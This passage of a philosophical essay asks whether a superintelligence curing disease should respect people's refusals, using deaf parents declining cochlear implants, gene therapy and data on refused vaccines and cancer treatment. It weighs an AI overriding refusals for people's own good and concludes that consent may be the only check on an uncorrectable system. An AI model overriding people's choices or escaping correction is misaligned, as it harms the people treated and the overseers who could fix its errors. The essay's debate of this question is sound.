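The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation* says that language deprivation affects perhaps as many as 70 per cent of deaf children, a rough guess taken from an article on a Boston University website. The danger is greatest for children of hearing parents, who make up more than nine in ten deaf children and whose families seldom know how to sign. A Deaf mother who signs to her baby prevents language deprivation whether or not the baby has an implant.

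Experts disagree about whether a child with an implant should also sign. Some advise against signing because they think the child needs constant practice in listening. Ann Geers and colleagues (2017) followed 97 implanted children to the later years of primary school. Over 70 per cent of those whose families had not signed reached a normal level of spoken language for their age, compared with 39 per cent of those whose families had signed for three years or more.

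Critics replied that Geers and colleagues may have mistaken an effect for a cause, since parents can stop signing if their child is learning to talk but will continue if the child is not. Most of the parents were also hearing and had only recently begun to sign, so their children had not had a fluent signed language.

Children of Deaf parents are a better test of fluent signing, but researchers have studied very few of them. Kathryn Davidson, Diane Lillo-Martin and Deborah Chen Pichler (2014) found that five implanted children who had signed from birth scored about as well in English as hearing children of Deaf parents. In Iran, Saeid Hassanzadeh (2012) found that seven implanted children of deaf parents did better than seven implanted children of hearing parents. Ouellette, however, reports that children of hearing parents tend to speak far better. Deaf parents who choose implants may be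 unusually committed, and samples of five and seven are too small to prove much. Elizabeth Fitzpatrick and colleagues reviewed the research in 2016 and concluded that it was too weak to show whether signing helps or hinders speech.

Given that uncertainty, learning to sign seems a sensible precaution. If signing slows speech development at all, the harm is probably modest for most children, while a child whose implant fails may lose much more if she has no sign language. The British Deaf Association also points out that a child needs a language in the months between her diagnosis and when her implant begins to work.

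### The Larson case

Lee Larson, a Deaf single mother near Grand Rapids, Michigan, used ASL at home with her two young deaf sons, Kyron and Christian. The local programme that taught in ASL had no room for the boys, so they went to a school that taught deaf children only through speech and listening, where they could not communicate with anyone. According to Ouellette, the school urged Larson to consider cochlear implants. She read about them, talked to people and decided against them. She said the boys could choose for themselves when they were older, and meanwhile she wanted them to have "a strong self-esteem, not trying to be something they are not". Their father agreed with her.

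Larson then went out of town and left her sons with a friend, who physically abused them. A court found that she had neglected them. In September 2001 it took temporary custody with her consent, and she began parenting classes to regain custody. The boys went to foster parents who did not use sign language.

In April 2002 Joseph Tevlin, the boys' court-appointed lawyer, asked Judge Kathleen Feeney to order implants. He argued that their brains needed sound to develop normally and that the best years for surgery were nearly over. The state prosecutor supported him, calling Larson's refusal medical neglect. But *Michigan Judge Rules Deaf Boys Needn't Undergo Surgery* (Hall, 2002) reports that no state agency supported him, and that the agency in charge of foster care told the judge its policy was to let parents decide about elective surgery.

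Larson's witnesses said that ASL gives a child's brain the language it needs to develop fully, even without speech. Robert Hoffmeister, a specialist in deaf studies, called the results of implants "all a roll of the dice". Harlan Lane, a psychologist and prominent defender of Deaf culture, testified that children born deaf do not do well with implants. Niparko's results eight years later suggest that Lane was too pessimistic about children who receive implants early. But the boys were already three and four when Feeney ruled, so they could expect less benefit than a baby would.

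After five days of testimony, Feeney refused the request on 4 October 2002. She said she had "no doubt it would be in their best interest to have implants" (Mcclellan, 2002, *Deaf mom gets the 'no' she wants*), but held that under Michigan law the decision belonged to Larson, because a court could overrule a parent about medical treatment only in an emergency. She also noted that Larson would not take part in the aftercare, and worried that Larson might shun her sons if they had implants, which Larson said she would never do. The ruling applied only while Larson kept her parental rights, and Feeney said she would reconsider the question if Larson lost them permanently.

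The Scottish judges who authorised transfusions for Witness children treated best interests as decisive. Feeney thought she knew what was best for the boys but still would not order it. One justification for the difference, set out in *Hearing Parents' Voices*, is that a transfusion is a single act, while an implant succeeds only after years of aftercare. A court can order surgery, but it can hardly make an unwilling mother practise listening with her sons every day. Larson's lawyer, David Gersch, also feared that if the boys came home speaking a language their mother could not use, the authorities might accuse her of neglect again.

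The evidence that the boys were failing also came largely from a school where nobody signed to them, and the state then placed them in a home where nobody signed either. If they lacked language, officials could have dealt with the problem much sooner by finding people who used ASL. Feeney suggested a school programme that taught ASL.

The ruling did not bind other courts because it came from a trial judge, but as of 2011 Ouellette knew of no court that had forced an implant on a child whose parents refused. Some judges had pressured parents in other ways. In 2010, a Mississippi court counted a mother's resistance to implants as one reason to leave her child with foster parents who wanted the child to have them.

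### What Deaf organisations have said

In June 1990 the FDA approved cochlear implants for children aged two and over, based on data from 200 children. The National Association of the Deaf's *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991), written by a committee that Lane chaired, condemned the decision as scientifically, procedurally and ethically unsound. The committee saw no evidence that the device materially helped children who had gone deaf early, and it urged surgeons to refuse to give these children implants. It complained that the FDA had consulted surgeons, manufacturers and parents but no Deaf organisations. It also held that society should not change a child biologically to move her from a minority into the majority, even if this would lighten her burdens.

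The scientific complaint was reasonable at the time. In CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention* (2001), the transcript of a conference call, the researcher Karen Kirk recalled that the first implanted children had shown only modest results. By 2001 the devices had improved, and the association had changed its position. In a 2000 statement, which appears in the same transcript, it recognised parents' right to choose implants and described them as a communication tool that does not cure deafness. It also held that parents of children born deaf had "a reasonable basis upon which to decline". Most of its recommendations were to give parents more information, including about Deaf adults who live well without implants.

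In a statement on hearing tests for babies, the National Association of the Deaf (2010) said that it "strongly supports informed parental choices". Its more recent campaigns focus on ensuring that every deaf child has a full language from birth. In effect, it has moved from asking surgeons not to give children implants to asking parents to use sign language with them.

Other organisations take different positions. The Canadian Association of the Deaf has no objection to adults who choose implants for themselves but worries about young children. In Britain, the Federation of Deaf People wanted implants withheld until adulthood, according to *Cochlear Implants*, a conference motion from the trade union UNISON. That policy would let children decide for themselves later, but it would deny early spoken language to those whose parents want it for them. The National Deaf Children's Society takes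 a more careful position in its *Implantable hearing devices position statement* (2016). It supports parents who decline an implant, provided that they do not neglect the child's language needs or overrule a young person's own informed choice, and Larson could have met both conditions.

Hearing parents have mostly chosen implants. About 25,500 American children had received them by 2009, and surgeons had implanted about 65,000 devices in American children by the end of 2019. In 2013 Donna Sorkin of the American Cochlear Implant Alliance estimated that about half of the American children who could benefit had an implant, compared with about 90 per cent in Britain and Flanders. Cost, low awareness and poor referral probably explain most of that gap, since Europe has Deaf communities too.

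Some Deaf parents choose implants for their children, though nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many do. Julie Mitchiner (2015) surveyed 17 Deaf families in North America who had chosen them, and most wanted their children to be fluent in both ASL and English. Some parents also change their minds. The documentary *Sound and Fury* (2000) followed a Deaf couple who decided against an implant for their daughter Heather, and Ouellette reports that they later accepted implants for her and others in the family.

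### Culture and the child's future

In 1997 Lane and the bioethicist Michael Grodin doubted that it would be right to implant deaf children even if the device gave most of them nearly normal hearing. They argued that Deaf people are a linguistic and cultural minority, and that a child born deaf has a place in that minority even if her parents can hear. They compared hearing parents to a couple who adopt a child of another race and may love her but know little about the culture she could belong to. They accepted that surgeons do not intend to destroy Deaf culture, but argued that if nearly every deaf child has an implant, few people will be left to carry it on.

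Robert Sparrow (2005) defended a similar claim. He argued that the prospect of an easier life with hearing does not settle the matter, because members of many minorities would have easier lives if they belonged to the majority. In his view, a society that changes the children and does nothing about the disadvantages treats the minority as a problem. Ouellette cites him as arguing that a cure for deafness would amount to genocide. That word is too strong for parents choosing for their own child, though a language can die out without anyone intending it.

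Dena Davis answered Lane and Grodin in the same journal in 1997, arguing that a physical trait does not make anyone a member of a culture. A deaf baby with hearing parents has not yet learned to sign or met a Deaf person, so her parents do not remove her from Deaf culture when they choose an implant. This is a good reply on behalf of hearing parents, but it does not count against Larson, whose sons were learning Deaf culture from their mother in the ordinary way.

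Another paper Davis published that year is more directly relevant to Larson. It uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an open future. An adult has the right to choose a career, a religion or a partner. A child will have those rights later, so her parents must not rule out important choices before she can make them. Davis applied this idea to Deaf parents who use genetic testing to have a deaf child. She argued that even if deafness is a culture, these parents wrong the child by confining her to a small group of people and a limited range of careers.

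The argument about selecting a deaf embryo also applies fairly well to declining an implant, though the two choices differ. A child of signing parents who gets an implant can learn both a signed and a spoken language, and can stop wearing the processor at 18 if she dislikes it, but if she grows up without an implant, she will have missed the chance to learn to talk at two.

The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no parent can keep every future open for a child. Parents who raise a child in one religion, or in a remote village, also make some lives much harder for the child to choose. That is true, but spoken language affects nearly every job and friendship outside the Deaf community, so lacking it limits a child more than missing most of the opportunities parents let pass. A better objection is that the implant may not work well enough to give the child spoken language, and that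 the years of therapy take time from other things. The open-future argument therefore gives Deaf parents a serious reason to accept an implant and keep signing. It gives a court much less reason to force one on them, because an implant may add few opportunities without a willing parent.

Neil Levy (2002) examined the arguments that deafness is not a disability, that treating it insults Deaf people, and that implants would end a valuable culture. He gave the first two some support but thought the case against implants depended on the third. He then argued that the first and third conflict, because removing the disadvantages of deafness would require a society in which everybody signed, and deaf people in that society would no longer form a separate community with its own culture. He concluded that hearing parents owe more to their child than to a culture they do not belong to. That conclusion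 does not apply to Deaf parents, who do belong to the culture. Deaf culture may also be able to survive in a society where everybody signs, since Welsh speakers have kept a distinct culture in a country where almost everyone can understand everyone else.

### Harm or difference

Levy took his example from Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where hereditary deafness was once so common that hearing people signed too. The anthropologist Nora Groce (1985) described how deaf islanders worked, married and took part in town life much like anyone else. They often had more schooling than their hearing neighbours, partly because the state paid for them to attend a mainland school for the deaf. Many Deaf and disabled writers conclude that deafness disables people only where others fail to accommodate it. On this view, the remedy for the boys' difficulties at school was a teacher who signed.

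The strongest evidence against that view is that accommodation cannot replace everything hearing provides. Even on Martha's Vineyard, a deaf man could not hear a shout behind him or a child crying in the next room, and he could not enjoy music as hearing people do. Flashing alarms solve only some of these problems. If everyone signed, hearing people would still have every option deaf people had, plus others.

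The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), accepts that a disability can involve losses but denies that it makes a life worse overall. Men cannot bear children, but we don't conclude that they are worse off for being men. She also thinks that people should take disabled people's testimony seriously. Many rate their lives highly, though non-disabled people regularly predict otherwise. One objection is that people adapt to what they have, and that a woman deaf from birth has never known what she is missing. But a hearing woman who has never known life as a native signer is also judging a life she hasn't lived.

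Parents can know that deafness is a disadvantage in today's society without resolving this dispute. In 2017 about 53 per cent of deaf Americans of working age had jobs, against 76 per cent of hearing ones, according to the National Deaf Center. That gap is a reason to want one's child to hear, even if prejudice causes all of it. Critics respond that racism also keeps people out of jobs, and nobody would recommend an operation to make black children white. The cases differ if hearing is useful in itself, as it seems to be, because the operation would then give the child an ability as well as protect her from prejudice. Nobody has been able to measure how much that ability adds to a life full of friends and language.

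### Gene therapy for one kind of deafness

Much of the argument over implants has been about a device that works imperfectly, but a new treatment comes closer to the case Lane and Grodin imagined. Some children are born deaf because neither copy of their OTOF gene works. Their ears detect sound, but without otoferlin, the protein the gene encodes, the inner hair cells cannot pass the signal to the nerve. In a single operation, a surgeon infuses the cochlea with harmless viruses that carry a working copy of the gene.

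On 23 April 2026 the FDA approved the first such therapy, Otarmeni, made by Regeneron. Its trial enrolled 24 children aged 10 months to 16 years. Of the 20 with results available after 24 weeks, 16 could hear sounds of 70 decibels or quieter, whereas before treatment they had heard nothing below 90. Ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels, so some of these children would still need hearing aids. *Sound effects*, a commentary on an earlier report of 12 patients, reports that three reached normal hearing. Most side effects were mild, such as ear infections and dizziness. The approval is provisional, and Regeneron must still show that the hearing lasts and improves speech and quality of life.

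A larger trial of a similar therapy in China treated 42 people aged from under one to 32. Mass General Brigham's *Hearing Restoration From Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness Lasts Years* reports that about 90 per cent of them gained hearing, with follow-up of up to two and a half years. Young children gained the most, though two of the three adults also improved.

WVBO-FM's *Children's Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026) reports that two children in Milwaukee were the first Americans to receive the approved treatment, Otarmeni, in August. By then, European regulators had accepted it for accelerated review, according to Hearing Review's *EMA Accepts Otarmeni Gene Therapy for OTOF-Related Hearing Loss for Review*. In Britain, MHRA's *Final Decision Letter* (2026) records that the regulator had agreed to a plan for studying it in children. Few families will face the decision,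 since only about 50 American babies a year have this form of deafness, but researchers are working on treatments for other forms.

Lane had told the Michigan court that an implant might rule out a later treatment that restored natural hearing. He was right about children with OTOF deafness, because the FDA's approval of gene therapy for them excludes any ear that already has an implant. A child whose gene therapy fails can still have an implant, though.

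In *Standing Our Ground* (2026), published two weeks after the approval, the National Association of the Deaf accepts gene therapy for life-threatening conditions but "firmly opposes its use to alter hearing status". This is closer to its 1991 position on implants than to its 2000 one. In the same statement, the association calls for informed choice, which is hard to reconcile with opposing one of the choices, and it makes no exception for a deaf adult who wants to hear. Gallaudet University, whose students are mostly deaf, responded more openly the day after the approval. Its panel on gene editing said that some Deaf families may want the therapy, that others will feel grief or resistance, and that each should decide with full information and without coercion.

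### A refuser who sees no suffering

The avoidable-suffering objection assumes that when people refuse help, serious suffering continues. Larson would have denied that her sons were suffering from deafness. To overrule her for their sake, a superintelligence would first have to decide that she was wrong about what makes a life go well, a question on which deaf people themselves disagree.

A parent's denial does not settle the matter, because the child lives with the result. The parents of the girl bitten by a dog also denied that she was in danger, despite the evidence. A superintelligence could test part of Larson's claim by finding out whether deaf children of signing parents have friends, learn to read, and are as happy as other children. If they were lonely or depressed despite good schools and fluent language, her case would be much weaker. If they were doing well, it would be hard to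 say what suffering her refusal had left unrelieved, though they might still have fewer choices than hearing children.

Both sides agree that language deprivation is a grave harm, and it falls mainly on children whose hearing parents do not sign. Many of those parents accepted an implant for their child. A system trying to reduce suffering among deaf children would probably do more good by offering those families a fluent signing tutor than by forcing implants on the children of the few Deaf parents who decline them.

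Gene therapy might also lead to a way to make the parents' refusal less final. Adults in the Chinese trial gained some hearing, but an adult who has never heard speech will probably not learn to understand it as a child does. If a superintelligence could restore both hearing and that early ability to learn, a girl could grow up Deaf and decide at 16 whether she wanted to hear. She would have lost some years of sound but little else through her parents' refusal. Some people in her position would surely accept. If many others declined after a full explanation of what hearing would add, that would be good evidence that their parents had not left them suffering.

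## How much suffering is due to refusal

The avoidable-suffering objection depends on how much suffering refusals would leave in place. Nobody has measured that, but we can say what someone would have to measure. Number the conditions a superintelligence could treat 1, 2, 3 and so on. Then

remaining suffering = N₁r₁b₁ + N₂r₂b₂ + N₃r₃b₃ + …

For each condition, N is the number of people who have it. The refusal rate, r, is the share of them who would refuse an effective remedy, or whose parents would refuse it for them, after someone had offered and explained it. The burden, b, is the average harm from each refusal, measured, for example, in deaths or years of healthy life lost.

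The suffering due to refusal is easy to overestimate, because people who refuse a treatment may have less to gain from it than other patients. In *Declination of Treatment, Racial and Ethnic Disparity, and Overall Survival* (2024), Freeman, Li and colleagues found that American breast cancer patients with high-risk scores on a gene test were less likely to decline chemotherapy than those with lower scores. The average benefit of chemotherapy would therefore overstate what the refusers lost. An estimate must also subtract any suffering the treatment would have caused.

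### COVID-19 deaths among unvaccinated Americans

The largest published death tolls relevant to refusal come from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia, Hanage and colleagues, 2023) covers 30 May 2021 to 3 September 2022, when any American adult could get a free vaccine. For each week and age group, it multiplies the number of unvaccinated people by the difference in death rates between unvaccinated and vaccinated people. It estimates that vaccination would have saved about 232,000 adults.

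Other estimates are similar. *COVID-19 preventable mortality*, by the American health research organisation KFF, put the number at 234,000 or more between June 2021 and March 2022, or 60 per cent of adult COVID-19 deaths in those months. Researchers at Brown University and Microsoft estimated 319,000. A co-author of the KFF analysis thought different methods might explain the gap (Michigan Public, 2022), but the Brown and Microsoft figure also starts in January 2021, before most adults could get a vaccine. Jia and colleagues note that their method and the Brown and Microsoft method both imply about 20,000 deaths a month.

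All these figures may be too high if vaccinated people were healthier to begin with. In an Austrian study, *Effectiveness of the First and Second Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Vaccine Dose*, people with two doses were 36 per cent less likely to die of causes other than COVID-19 than unvaccinated people of the same age and sex. The vaccine can hardly explain most of that difference, so some of the 232,000 would probably have died anyway. Jia and colleagues' estimate could also be too low, because they did not count the people whom the unvaccinated infected.

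The estimate of 232,000 deaths over fifteen months covers all unvaccinated adults, whatever their reason. In a KFF poll in June 2021, 14 per cent of American adults said they would definitely not get the vaccine, which was free and safe, and another 19 per cent were unvaccinated but had not ruled it out. If both groups died at the same rate, the definite refusers account for about 100,000 of the deaths. The true number is probably higher, since many of the undecided got vaccinated later.

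### Cancer patients who decline treatment

Freeman and colleagues studied 2.8 million American breast cancer patients diagnosed between 2004 and 2020. Of those offered each treatment, 9.6 per cent declined chemotherapy, 6.1 per cent radiotherapy, 5.0 per cent hormone therapy and 0.6 per cent surgery. Only 0.4 per cent declined everything. Surgery is frightening, so the low refusal rate suggests that patients will accept a lot of hardship when they can see what a treatment does for them.

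Elsewhere, published refusal rates range from 0.2 per cent, for surgery on cancer of the womb lining, to 20 per cent, for chemotherapy among women of 65 and over with one high-risk type of breast cancer, according to *Exploring behavioural motivations of treatment refusal in cancer* (Gleeson, Hart and colleagues, 2025). Researchers also define refusal differently. A Taiwanese study, *Characteristics, survival, and related factors of newly diagnosed colorectal cancer patients*, reported that 8.7 per cent of patients refused treatment, but it counted anyone who had received none within four months of diagnosis. That method risks including patients who did not refuse. *Factors Associated With Patient's Refusal of Recommended Cancer Surgery* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) examined 29,932 Americans who never had the operation their doctors recommended. Only 37.5 per cent had refused it, and the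 records gave no specific reason for the rest.

The most quoted evidence on the harm done by refusal comes from Skyler Johnson and colleagues at Yale. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death*, they searched the records of 1.68 million Americans whose cancer had not spread to distant organs, and found 281 who had chosen alternative medicine instead of any conventional treatment. They compared each with two similar patients who had conventional treatment. According to the study's abstract, which theMednet reproduces, the alternative medicine group's risk of death was 2.5 times as high overall, 5.7 times for breast cancer, 4.6 for colorectal cancer and 2.2 for lung cancer. Men who chose alternative medicine for prostate cancer did no worse, probably because many early prostate cancers grow slowly.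 Johnson told Survivors' Table that about 55 per cent of the alternative medicine group were alive after five years, compared with 78 per cent of those who had conventional treatment.

So few patients make this choice that it adds little to the total, despite these alarming ratios. Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer*, found 273 women who had used only alternative medicine among 2.16 million with breast cancer. After five years, 60.1 per cent were alive, compared with 85.4 per cent of women who had conventional treatment. That is about 69 extra deaths among women diagnosed over eleven years, in a database that covers some 70 per cent of American cancers. Nearly 50,000 other women had no treatment, and fewer than half of them survived five years. Many were old or had advanced cancer, and the study does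 not report how many had refused treatment.

Far more patients refuse part of a treatment than all of it. In the data of Freeman and colleagues, about 240,000 patients declined some of what their doctors recommended, and 8,516 declined all of it. A partial refusal usually does less harm, but it can still be harmful. In another study by Johnson's team, described in Physician's Weekly, 258 patients combined conventional treatment with complementary medicine. Their risk of death was twice that of similar patients, and 34 per cent had refused chemotherapy, against about 3 per cent of other patients. Once the researchers took refusals and delays into account, complementary medicine itself made no clear difference to the risk of death.

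### Medicines that people do not take

In 2003 the World Health Organization estimated that only about half of patients with chronic illnesses in rich countries take their medicines as prescribed. Refusal accounts for only part of this. Lars Osterberg and Terrence Blaschke (2005) reported the reasons patients typically give for missing their medicines. Thirty per cent forgot, 16 per cent had other priorities, 11 per cent decided to leave out doses, 9 per cent lacked information and 7 per cent mentioned emotional factors. The rest gave no reason. Only the 11 per cent were plainly refusing, though some of those who cited other priorities or gave no reason may have been refusing too. Ayoade and colleagues note that women often stop or decline hormone therapy for breast cancer because they have side effects or fear them.

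Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues (2011) gave American heart attack patients free drugs to test whether cost was stopping them from taking their medication. Patients who paid the usual charges took between 36 and 49 per cent of what they should have, depending on the drug, and free drugs raised that by only four to six percentage points. Convenience seems to matter more. In a trial by Simon Thom and colleagues (2013), 86 per cent of patients given several heart drugs in one pill said they took them regularly, compared with 65 per cent of those given separate pills.

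A man who forgets his tablets has already agreed to take them. A superintelligence that helps only with consent could remind him every morning or offer him a single-dose cure. His illness would count as remaining suffering only if he turned these down.

### Deaths from poor care or none

Far more people die because they cannot get good care than because they refuse it. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) compared death rates in 137 low- and middle-income countries with those in 23 rich countries that have strong health systems. It estimated that good health care could have prevented 8.6 million deaths in 2016. Of the people who died, 5.0 million had received poor care and 3.6 million had not used care. The Lancet Global Health Commission published the same split in *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable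 Development Goals era*. When Kruk and colleagues varied their assumptions, the number who had not used care ranged from 2.4 to 5.7 million.

The 3.6 million estimate rests on household surveys of whether people used health services, and takes no account of why they didn't, so it isn't a count of refusals. A woman who gives birth at home because the nearest clinic is a day's walk away counts as not using services, but she hasn't refused care. The 5.0 million may also include some refusals, because Kruk and colleagues treated keeping patients in care as the health system's job, so they attributed a death to poor care even if the patient had started treatment and then chosen to stop.

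Kakietek, Eberwein and colleagues (2024), in *To what extent did households in developing countries forgo needed healthcare*, used phone surveys that did ask for reasons. In 2021, among households that needed care but did not get it, 45 per cent blamed a lack of money or transport, 40 per cent a lack of staff, supplies or open clinics, 6 per cent the pandemic, and 8 per cent something else. Refusal could account for only a small part of these answers. But the surveys asked about care that people had been unable to get, so they would have missed anyone who did not want care.

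If a quarter of the 3.6 million had refused good care, which is a generous assumption, refusal would account for 900,000 of the 8.6 million deaths, or about a tenth. Newer figures suggest that access is still a problem. The World Bank (2025) reports that 4.6 billion people lack essential health services. *Healthcare Access vs. Quality Healthcare* projects 3.5 million deaths from lack of access and 6 million from poor care for 2024, though it draws on mixed sources and is less reliable than the study by Kruk and colleagues.

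A superintelligence that helped only with consent could prevent nearly all deaths from poverty, distance and bad medicine. As it did, refusal would account for a growing share of the remaining deaths. This already happened with COVID-19 in the United States, where the vaccine was free and could have saved most of the adults who died of the disease after June 2021.

### A worked example

Suppose a superintelligence invents a painless injection that cures any cancer and has no side effects. Cancer now kills nearly 10 million people a year, so assume that 10 million would die each year without the injection. At a low refusal rate of 0.6 per cent (the rate for breast cancer surgery), 60,000 of them would refuse it and die. At a middle rate of 5 per cent (hormone therapy), 500,000 would. At a high rate of 20 per cent (the highest that Gleeson and colleagues found), 2 million would, and the injection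 would still save 8 million.

If each refusal shortens healthy life by 15 years, the middle estimate is 10 million × 0.05 × 15, or 7.5 million healthy years lost for each year's patients. The table shows the results of changing one assumption while keeping the other two at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Range | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.6% to 20% | 0.9 million to 30 million |
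| Years lost per refusal | 5 to 25 | 2.5 million to 12.5 million |
| People affected | 9 million to 11 million | 6.75 million to 8.25 million |

The refusal rate matters by far the most, and we know the least about it. The years lost per refusal might be fewer than 15, because refusers tend to be old. Freeman and colleagues found that the odds of declining chemotherapy more than doubled with every ten years of age. But a system that could cure cancer could perhaps also cure heart disease and dementia, in which case a woman who refused at 80 would give up many more years than she would today.

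### Why present refusal rates may mislead

The injection's refusal rate might well be near the bottom of the range. Gleeson and colleagues asked 39 people who had refused a cancer treatment to rank 44 possible motives, then sorted the people into eight groups with similar answers. The largest group, of eight people, thought their chances were too poor even with treatment. Others worried about side effects, cost or being a burden to their families. A free and painless cure would meet all these concerns. It might not satisfy the 13 people, a third of the sample, whose groups stood out for religious or spiritual beliefs or for wanting to heal naturally. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through a website that pays volunteers, so this fraction is only a rough indication of how many people might still refuse a perfect treatment.

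But better treatment has not always reduced refusals. *Racial Disparities among Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Other Pacific Islander Patients* cites American data in which refusal of radiotherapy stayed level for decades while the treatment became less toxic. Among the breast cancer patients, refusal of radiotherapy and surgery rose between 2004 and 2020, though refusal of chemotherapy fell slightly. Most of the staff interviewed for *Landscape of pediatric cancer treatment refusal and abandonment in the US* expected more refusals in future, and many blamed online misinformation or declining trust in medicine. The COVID-19 vaccine was about as close to a quick, free and safe remedy as medicine gets, and one American adult in seven ruled it out. Distrust of a superintelligence offering treatment could lead to similar refusal rates, and we can't tell from the trials of persuasion how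 much better explanations would reduce them.

Cancer is also a condition almost everybody wants to be rid of, whereas people may be much warier of remedies that would change their mood, personality or lifespan. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 per cent of American adults said they would not want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or beyond. Some may have been picturing decades of frailty, which such treatments would be meant to prevent. Jason Riis and colleagues (2008) found that young people were much less willing to take a pill to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as empathy, than to improve traits like alertness. Some people with bipolar disorder stop taking lithium because they miss their highs. For remedies like these, a refusal rate of 20 per cent could easily be too low. The burden would also be harder to estimate,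 since many refusers, like Larson, would deny that they had lost anything.

### What the total can settle

Even a low refusal rate can leave a great many people suffering, since one per cent of the world's eight billion people is 80 million. Defenders of opt-in-only help may be right that hardly anyone would refuse, but they would still have to accept suffering on that scale.

If the total turned out to be small, premise 2 of the objection would fail as it stands, because it is about a large amount of suffering. Some critics would still think it wrong to let one man die of kidney failure when an injection would cure him, even if a million other patients accepted the injection. They could drop premise 2 and rely on premises 3 and 4, which are about whether forced treatment would do him comparable harm and whether his refusal is a good enough reason to let him die.

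Even if refusal causes a great deal of suffering, it does not follow that people should be treated without their consent. Perhaps 100,000 or more Americans died after refusing a COVID-19 vaccine. Someone who believes that each of them was entitled to refuse has a strong reason to want better explanations and more trustworthy institutions, but does not have to conclude that they should have been vaccinated by force for their own good.

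## Where a superintelligence differs from a doctor

In most of the court cases, a doctor had one treatment to offer, little time and a judge to answer to. A superintelligence might be able to offer many treatments and wait indefinitely for an answer, with no judge overseeing it. Some of these differences strengthen the case for asking for consent and others weaken it.

### An offer that stays open

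Jessie Jones's doctors had one afternoon to persuade her. If the man with kidney failure refuses his injection today, a superintelligence can offer it again every year for the rest of his life. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people still refusing change their minds each year. Then 60 per cent would still be refusing after ten years, and 36 per cent after twenty. Most refusers who lived long enough would eventually accept, but on average they would first spend about twenty years ill. The share still refusing would probably fall more slowly in practice, because the least determined people would accept first.

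For slow illnesses that remain curable, this strengthens the case for consent. Treating the man by force today gains him only the years before he would have agreed. But a patient who is bleeding to death can refuse only once, and a child whose parents refuse for ten years may lose the best chance of learning to understand speech. A superintelligence might postpone some of these deadlines, for example by slowing a disease, but that is also a treatment the patient may refuse.

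Repeated offers can also become harassment. Bernice Brooks had been assured that nobody would press her about blood again, and a patient could reasonably want the same assurance from a machine that could keep asking indefinitely. Patients should be able to stop the offers and reopen the question themselves.

### Remedies made to fit the refuser

Surgeons who could not give Jehovah's Witnesses blood learned to operate with less of it. A superintelligence could work around many more objections. Some parents refuse the rubella vaccine because manufacturers grow the virus in cells descended from a fetus aborted in the 1960s, and a superintelligence could find other cells to use. For Witnesses who still refuse red cells, it could design an oxygen carrier made without blood. It could also design a cure for gangrene that would have spared C's foot.

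A doctor who proposes treating a patient by force can sometimes say truthfully that nothing else will work. A superintelligence could rarely say that until it had tried to design an alternative the patient would accept, so its ability to invent strengthens the case for consent. If a patient refused a drug because they distrusted AI, it might overcome the objection by publishing the formula and letting human chemists make the drug and human doctors test it.

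Inventing a better treatment does not help when someone objects to the result. A woman who wants to stay deaf will not find hearing attractive however the treatment is designed, and a man who thinks 80 years is enough will not want to live to 200.

### Advice that nobody can check

A superintelligence may recommend a treatment for reasons no human can follow. This need not matter if people can check the results. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it helped, because trials had shown that it worked. Researchers could likewise give the kidney injection to a thousand volunteers, ask another thousand to wait, and count how many in each group still needed dialysis.

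Some advice is harder to test. A drug designed for one woman's genes can be tested only on her, and a trial would have to run for thirty years to detect a harm that takes that long to appear. No trial could settle a question of values like C's.

When nobody can test a superintelligence's claim about a treatment, a person who rejects the claim has not made a mistake that a soft paternalist could correct, so the case for respecting his refusal is stronger than in ordinary medicine. But a patient who accepts advice she cannot check is trusting the adviser, so her agreement is poor evidence that the treatment is good for her. That is a reason to test more and go slowly, but it doesn't give the system better grounds for acting without her agreement.

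### An override without appeal

Malette could sue her doctor, Pindo Mulla's lawsuit exposed the errors in the fax, and a curator questioned the extra vaccine doses in the dog bite case. Each time, someone outside the hospital could examine what the doctors had done or wanted to do.

Critics have already noted that existing AI lacks such checks. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the values it wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they want Claude to use its judgement much as experienced senior professionals do. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that people trust professionals with discretion partly because professionals, unlike Claude, can lose their licences, their jobs or a lawsuit.

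Anthropic can retrain or withdraw Claude, but if nobody could overrule a superintelligence, nobody could correct its mistakes. One mistaken idea about what is good for people might then affect everyone it treated. A patient who distrusts one surgeon can find another, but she might have nowhere else to go if a single system ran every hospital. Keeping judges in charge would help less if they depended on the system for their facts, as the duty judge in Madrid depended on the fax.

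A patient's power to say no may be the only check left on a superintelligence. This difference strengthens the case for consent the most, because it holds even if the superintelligence makes far fewer mistakes than doctors do.

### A changed world around the refuser

Suppose everyone except the man and a few others accepts the kidney injection. The dialysis clinics lose their patients and close. When he first refused the injection, he could stay on dialysis, but now he will die without it, even though nobody has forced him to accept. Similarly, each family that chooses gene therapy for a deaf child leaves a smaller signing community for the families that don't.

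Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early book-length plan for a benevolent superintelligence, discusses people who decline the superintelligence's technology. Yudkowsky borrowed the term "pedestrians" for them and wrote that they still have rights, so others can't just run them over. He imagined the system offering everyone a share of the solar system and the chance to live as a mind running on a computer. People could also stay on Earth, for good or while they thought about it. If enough of them stayed, he thought it would be fair to leave them the planet.

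Other people's cures change the world around those who refuse, which weakens the argument that opt-in-only help leaves refusers as they were. This does not justify treating them by force, since other people's cures do not make a refuser dangerous. It would be better to keep the old alternatives available. A superintelligence could run a dialysis clinic for a few hundred people at little cost, which would also reduce the danger that Amodei's "underclass" of refusers falls further behind. But the man cannot ask other patients to stay ill to keep his clinic open.

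### Governing people and treating them

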